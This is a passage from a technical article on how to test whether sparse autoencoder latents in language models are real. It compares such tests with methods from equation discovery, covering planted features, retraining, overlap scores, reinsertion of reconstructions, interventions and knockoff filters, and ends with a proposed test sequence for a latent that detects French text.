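Both formulas are exact, so testing the layer's output can't distinguish them, but changing the inside of the layer can. If a researcher switches off the neuron that computes ReLU(−x), the layer outputs ReLU(x). Deleting the second term of the first formula gives the same result, but deleting either term of the second leaves −x or 2ReLU(x), and neither matches. A transcoder trained only on inputs and outputs is trained without this information. Shi and colleagues also review methods that split the trained weights into components, which use the computation directly rather than samples of its results.

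## Which tests can interpretability borrow, and what must change?

Most tests from equation discovery have some counterpart for SAEs. In the table, "in use" means researchers have applied the test to SAEs, and "inference" means only an argument supports the transfer so far.

| Equation discovery | Sparse dictionaries | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Planted equations | Artificial activations, or networks with known features or behaviours | In use |
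| Refitting on resampled data | Retraining with new seeds, sizes or data | In use, mostly for seeds |
| Checking the data before the fit | Checking the overlap of atoms that are active together | In use, but only after training |
| Forward simulation | Running the network on the SAE's reconstruction | In use |
| New starting conditions | Interventions | In use |
| New starting conditions | Unseen combinations of features | Artificial data only; an inference for language models |
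| Units and conservation laws | Constraints from the network's weights | Partly in use through transcoders; otherwise an inference |
| Knockoffs (decoy candidates) | Decoy latents | Tried on a small language model |

### Planting features and behaviours

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark of artificial activations a lower-bound test. It builds every activation from feature directions, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real language model. But Shi and colleagues point out that passing establishes recovery only for the chosen way of generating data, and that the score depends on how one matches atoms to features.

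The test data needs the most change, because real features occur together in patterns that random draws don't reproduce. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* takes these patterns from real text. The true features are common words, each data point records which of them appear in a passage, and a small network learns to compress that record. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) offers a complete but tiny language model as a testbed, with five layers and a width of 256, trained on simple stories. Its neurons specialise in things like surface syntax and the states of characters, so researchers can't use it to test whether a method would find features for abstract reasoning.

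Researchers can also plant a behaviour in a model and test whether a method finds it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies models trained to have known quirks, and looks for signs of each quirk among the 150 highest-ranked latents of an SAE. It leaves SAEs out of its main results because their scores on prompts unrelated to the quirk were so noisy that little signal remained. The SAE came from the model before the quirk was added, so it may have had no latent for the quirk.

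Klishin and colleagues' check on their own equations suggests another test, though applying it to SAEs is an inference. A researcher could treat a trained SAE's atoms and codes as the truth, generate activations from them, add noise the size of the SAE's usual error, and train a new SAE on the result. If the new SAE doesn't recover a latent, the method could not have found that latent reliably even if it were real. The test would not expose absorption, because training would favour the absorbed dictionary again.

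### Retraining instead of resampling

When researchers resample the data in equation discovery, the list of candidate terms stays the same, so they can count how often each term is selected. Each newly trained SAE has a new dictionary, so they must first match atoms across dictionaries, usually with a cutoff on cosine similarity. The guarantee from stability selection also no longer applies, because Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound on false selections requires a fixed set of candidates.

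Researchers can still keep only the atoms that recur across SAEs, much as Fasel and colleagues keep only terms with a high inclusion probability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms of several SAEs for GPT-2, removed near-duplicates and built new SAEs from the atoms that recurred most often. After brief further training, these SAEs explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones. The training also made some atoms less reproducible, which suggests that less reproducible directions help with reconstruction.

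Retraining with a new seed is a mild test because everything else stays the same. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) makes two predictions that allow stricter tests. If language models are built on a definite set of basic features, some latents of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one, and SAEs trained on different kinds of text should share the features common to both. The paper proves that even an SAE with too few atoms approximately recovers the most common features if the data are well behaved. However, the undersized SAEs in Chanin and colleagues' work on hedging mixed correlated features together, which is a reason for caution.

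A latent that reappears when the seed, size and text change is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but it may still be wrong, as the absorption example showed.

### Checking which atoms overlap

Gallo and colleagues can compute their moment matrix M before fitting because they know the candidate functions in advance. An SAE learns its atoms during training, so the equivalent check comes afterwards. For a set of atoms that are active together, let G be the matrix of their dot products. If two codes that use these atoms differ by d, the squared distance between their reconstructions is dᵀGd, just as dᵀMd measures the difference between two equations. If G has a zero eigenvalue, some different codes produce the same reconstruction.

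Nelson and colleagues score G by the average squared distance of its eigenvalues from 1. The score is 0 if the atoms are perpendicular. For the four atoms that could represent one text as either French law or German medicine, the eigenvalues are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the score is 0.5. On Pythia-160M, adding the overlap penalty lowered the average score from 0.18 to 0.11.

Because the score is an average, it can hide a very small eigenvalue. Nelson and colleagues estimate the score from the 80 atoms that respond most strongly to an activation. If two of those atoms were identical and the rest were perpendicular, the score would be only 0.025, yet the SAE could split the strength between the identical two in any way. Also reporting the smallest eigenvalue, as Gallo and colleagues do for equations, would reveal this with little extra computation.

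A good result shows that the codes are nearly unique for this dictionary. It doesn't show that the atoms are right.

### Putting the reconstruction back into the network

Simulating an equation forward shows whether its small errors matter. For an SAE, researchers run the network up to the chosen layer, replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, let the remaining layers run and compare the outputs. The usual score is based on the prediction loss, which is lower when the network gives the correct next token a higher probability:

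loss recovered = (loss with the activation set to zero − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with the activation set to zero − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 3.00, the reconstruction raises it to 3.28, and setting the activation to zero raises it to 10. The reconstruction gets a nearly perfect score of 0.96, even though a rise of 0.28 means that the network typically gives the correct token about a quarter less probability than before. The score is high because setting the activation to zero does far more damage than even a mediocre reconstruction.

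*TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which uses SAEs on a transformer that models how patients' diseases progress, instead compares the new predictions with the network's original ones. This can reveal changes that don't show up in the average loss, since some predictions may improve while others get worse.

Reinserting the reconstruction is a poor test of individual latents. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' comparisons, SAEs trained on 25 million, 50 million and 500 million activations all scored 0.961, even though most features learned from 50 million activations did not closely match those learned from 500 million. Among the four kinds of SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, the one with the most reproducible latents led to the highest loss (4.00), and the one with the least reproducible led to the lowest (3.91).

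These results are expected, because the later layers receive only the reconstruction, not the code behind it. A dictionary with absorbed features can reconstruct an activation perfectly and get a perfect score. Similarly, the one-way wave equation passes forward simulation if it is tested only on the soliton it was fitted to. A bad score is therefore evidence against an SAE, but a good score provides little evidence about what any one latent represents.

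Reinserting a reconstruction at one layer is also a milder test than simulating an equation, where the errors of each step feed into the next. Reinserting reconstructions at several layers at once would be closer to a simulation.

### Interventions and unseen combinations

An engineer can test an equation in new conditions by starting the machine from a different state. Similarly, an interpretability researcher can remove a latent's contribution to the activation, or increase it, and run the rest of the network. The latent's description should predict the result. For example, strengthening a latent for French should make French words more likely. The researcher should also try changes of the same size in other directions, because any large change can disturb the output.

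Running the later layers for every latent takes time, so Li looked for a cheaper way to predict whether removing matching latents from two SAEs would have the same effect. Li compared what the two latents add to the activations. The squared difference, relative to the first latent's contribution, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where r is the ratio of the latents' overall strengths, c is the cosine between their atoms, and ρ is the cosine between their strengths across all inputs. Two equally strong latents with c and ρ both at 0.9 already have a difference of 0.38, well above Li's cutoff of 0.25. This rule wrongly predicted the result of the full test for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. It can't replace the full test entirely, though. One pair had a difference of 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on a new set of images.

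A successful intervention shows that changing the latent affects the output, but the latent could still be a mixture of features rather than a single true one.

Tests on unseen combinations have so far used artificial data. Researchers rarely control what a language model was trained on, but they choose the text used to train the SAE. They could leave out all French legal text, for example, and check whether the latents for French and for law are both active on it. This would test the SAE on a combination that is new to it, though not to the language model.

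### Constraints from the weights

Units and conservation laws have no obvious counterpart in neural networks, because activations have no physical units and no known quantity must stay constant from one layer to the next. But researchers know the network's weights, which restrict how it can use an activation.

The two networks described earlier have identical activations (x₁, x₂), but the next layer of one uses the two numbers separately, while the next layer of the other uses their sum and difference. SAEs trained on these activations can't distinguish the networks, but a researcher can by comparing the next layer's weights. An atom along x₁ affects one next-layer neuron in the first network and both in the second. A researcher might therefore prefer atoms that each affect few neurons, although a network's true features may not have this property.

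Interpretability's nearest equivalent to a conservation law is that a direction cannot affect the output if all later weights cancel it. A researcher could therefore reject any claim that the network uses such a direction, but large weight matrices probably cancel few directions completely.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) proposes a weight-based account of latents. Transcoders bring in some of the network's computation during training, because they must predict a layer's output from its input. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares them with SAEs in an image generator, using the same architecture and training set-up. The SAEs reconstructed the layer's output from that same output. In all six comparisons, the transcoders balanced error and sparsity about as well as the SAEs or slightly better. The extra constraint therefore seems to do little harm, but these results don't show that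 it leads to truer features. A direct test would be to plant features in a small network and train both SAEs and transcoders on it.

### How knockoffs work

A knockoff is a decoy that resembles a real candidate but has no connection of its own to the quantity being predicted. If a method selects decoys almost as readily as real candidates, many of its selections are probably false. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) uses this idea to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selections that are false.

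The first step is to build a decoy for every candidate. The decoys must have the same correlations with one another as the originals do, and each decoy must have the same correlation with every other candidate as its original has. Only the correlation between a decoy and its own original can vary, and it should be as low as possible so that a method can tell the two apart. Two candidates with a correlation of 0.5 can have decoys that are uncorrelated with their originals. For v and v² in the falling-ball data, which have a correlation of −0.96, the simplest construction gives each decoy a correlation of 0.92 with its original, so the test has little power to recognise a true term.

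Next, the researcher fits one model to the originals and decoys together. A common statistic for candidate j is

Wⱼ = |coefficient of the original| − |coefficient of its decoy|

A large positive W is evidence that the candidate matters. If a candidate is irrelevant, swapping it with its decoy makes no statistical difference, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. About as many irrelevant candidates should therefore have W above a threshold t as below −t, and nearly all candidates with W below −t will be irrelevant.

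The last step is to choose the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and select every candidate with W ≥ t. The false discovery rate is then at most q. If 40 candidates are above t and 3 are below −t, the ratio is 4/40, which is just low enough for q = 0.1. Because of the added 1, the rule can't select fewer than ten candidates at this level. That suits a long list of latents better than a three-term equation.

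The original method assumed a linear law and at least as many samples as candidates. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) removed both restrictions, but its version requires knowing the joint distribution of the candidates. It defines a candidate as null if it is independent of the outcome once all the other candidates are known. Under this definition, if x₃ = x₁ − x₂, all three are null even if the outcome depends on them, because each can be calculated from the other two.

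A single soliton creates this situation because it satisfies cuₓ = 6uuₓ + uₓₓₓ. The decoys for these three terms must be exact copies, so every W is zero and the method selects none of the terms. This is better than resampling, which selects the false term uₓ every time.

In *Data-driven sparse identification of governing PDEs via knockoff filters*, Thanasutives, Ke and Kawahara (2026) used knockoffs to screen the candidate terms for five known partial differential equations. After further pruning, which the knockoff guarantee does not cover, they recovered the right terms for all five, including the KdV equation with 50% noise.

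### Knockoffs on SAE latents

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies knockoffs to an SAE for Pythia-70M with 32,768 latents. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, made a decoy for each, and trained a classifier with an L1 penalty to predict the label from all 1,024 latents and decoys.

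With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 latents, about 25% of those tested. The threshold for W was 0.158, and W averaged 0.363 for the selected latents and 0.011 for the others. The selection rule implies that at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or less. The reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the training sentences, so it doesn't show how well the latents predict sentiment in new reviews.

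The limit of 10% false selections is less certain than it looks, because Enkhbayar drew the decoys from a Gaussian distribution. Latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the ten highest-scoring latents was active on only 5% of inputs, whereas a Gaussian decoy almost never exactly equals the value its original takes when inactive. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, proved that the false discovery rate can rise in proportion to the error in the assumed distribution. A planted test could measure the effect here by giving artificial activations a label that depends on a few known latents and counting how many of the selected latents are not among them.

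The method doesn't support Enkhbayar's further conclusion that the other 75% of the latents carry no information about sentiment, because it limits false selections, not missed ones. If two latents carry the same information, each is null given the other, and the method may select neither. Irrelevant latents should have negative values of W about half the time, so a negative value doesn't show that a latent is misleading, contrary to Enkhbayar's suggestion. Because the test included only 512 latents, a latent may have been selected only because it is correlated with one of the 32,256 that were left out.

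Even perfect knockoffs would test only whether a latent is related to the label. A latent for exclamation marks might help predict whether a review is positive, even if the network never uses it to judge sentiment. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association doesn't imply causal importance and recommends combining knockoffs with interventions.

### Testing whether a latent detects French

Suppose a researcher concludes from the texts that most strongly activate a latent that it detects French text. This could mean that the latent is a good detector, that the network uses it, or that it is a feature of the network and not an accident of one SAE. The table lists the tests roughly from least to most effort, so that a bad claim fails early. Most of the steps have precedents, but the sequence is a proposal.

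| Test | Rough cost | Result that would sink the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Labelled passages in French and other languages | Minutes | The latent misses much of the French, or responds to Italian as well |
| 2. Unusual French: verse, slang, legal text, text without accents | Minutes | It responds only to accented letters or a few common words |
| 3. Knockoffs, with "French" as the label | Under an hour | It is no better than its decoy, so it is not *the* latent for French |
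| 4. Removing or strengthening the latent | About an hour | French words become no more or less likely than after a random change of the same size |
| 5. A planted feature as common as French | Under an hour per SAE | This type of SAE regularly fails to find such a feature |
| 6. An SAE for the same network with random weights | Hours | It has an equally good latent for French |
| 7. New SAEs with other seeds and text | Hours per SAE | None has a latent with a similar atom that is active on the same passages |

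The first test needs French and other passages in realistic proportions. If 1% of passages are French, and the latent is active on 95% of those and 1% of the rest, only about half of the passages that activate it are French, so it is less accurate than those rates suggest. The comparison languages matter too, because a latent for Romance languages would look like a perfect French latent if every other passage were in English or Chinese.

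Researchers already use language as one of the concepts in sparse probing. Chanin found that the newer version of this test, with 113 data sets, was the most reliable measure examined. Using one latent, researchers can distinguish two SAEs whose scores differ by 0.004, compared with 0.035 for the older version. These figures are averages over many tasks, so a test of French alone would be noisier.

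Failing a later test may undermine only part of the claim. If the latent passes the first two tests and fails the fourth, it is still a useful detector of French, but there is no evidence that the network uses it. The fifth test evaluates the method rather than this particular latent, so failing it removes a reason for confidence but doesn't prove the latent wrong. The sixth test matters because French has distinctive words, and Heap and colleagues found that SAEs can detect particular words even in a network with random weights.

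A latent that passes all seven tests detects its feature well on varied text, affects the output as expected and recurs across SAEs. It could still have a slightly wrong atom, or miss some French text because more specific latents have absorbed part of the feature.

### The cost of testing

One objection is that training SAEs repeatedly with different seeds would take too much compute for large models. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor to train each SAE. At that rate, one processor would need 65 days to train five SAEs for each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, and 48 days to train 96 seeds for a single layer. The largest language models are far bigger than Gemma-2-2B, and one SAE can have millions of latents.

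But few claims require all of this. Many bad ones should fail in the first few minutes of testing, before anyone trains a new SAE. When retraining is necessary, researchers can reuse the new SAEs to test every other claim about that layer. Planted tests also take little compute. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark takes 15 to 20 minutes per SAE on an H100, a newer processor.

This reply works for individual claims, but not for checking every latent in a large model. An alternative is to test a random sample. If 20 out of 100 randomly chosen latents fail, the failure rate for the whole dictionary is probably between 13% and 29%, whether it has ten thousand latents or ten million. The sample doesn't show whether any particular latent outside it would pass, so a latent that an important decision depends on would still need its own tests.
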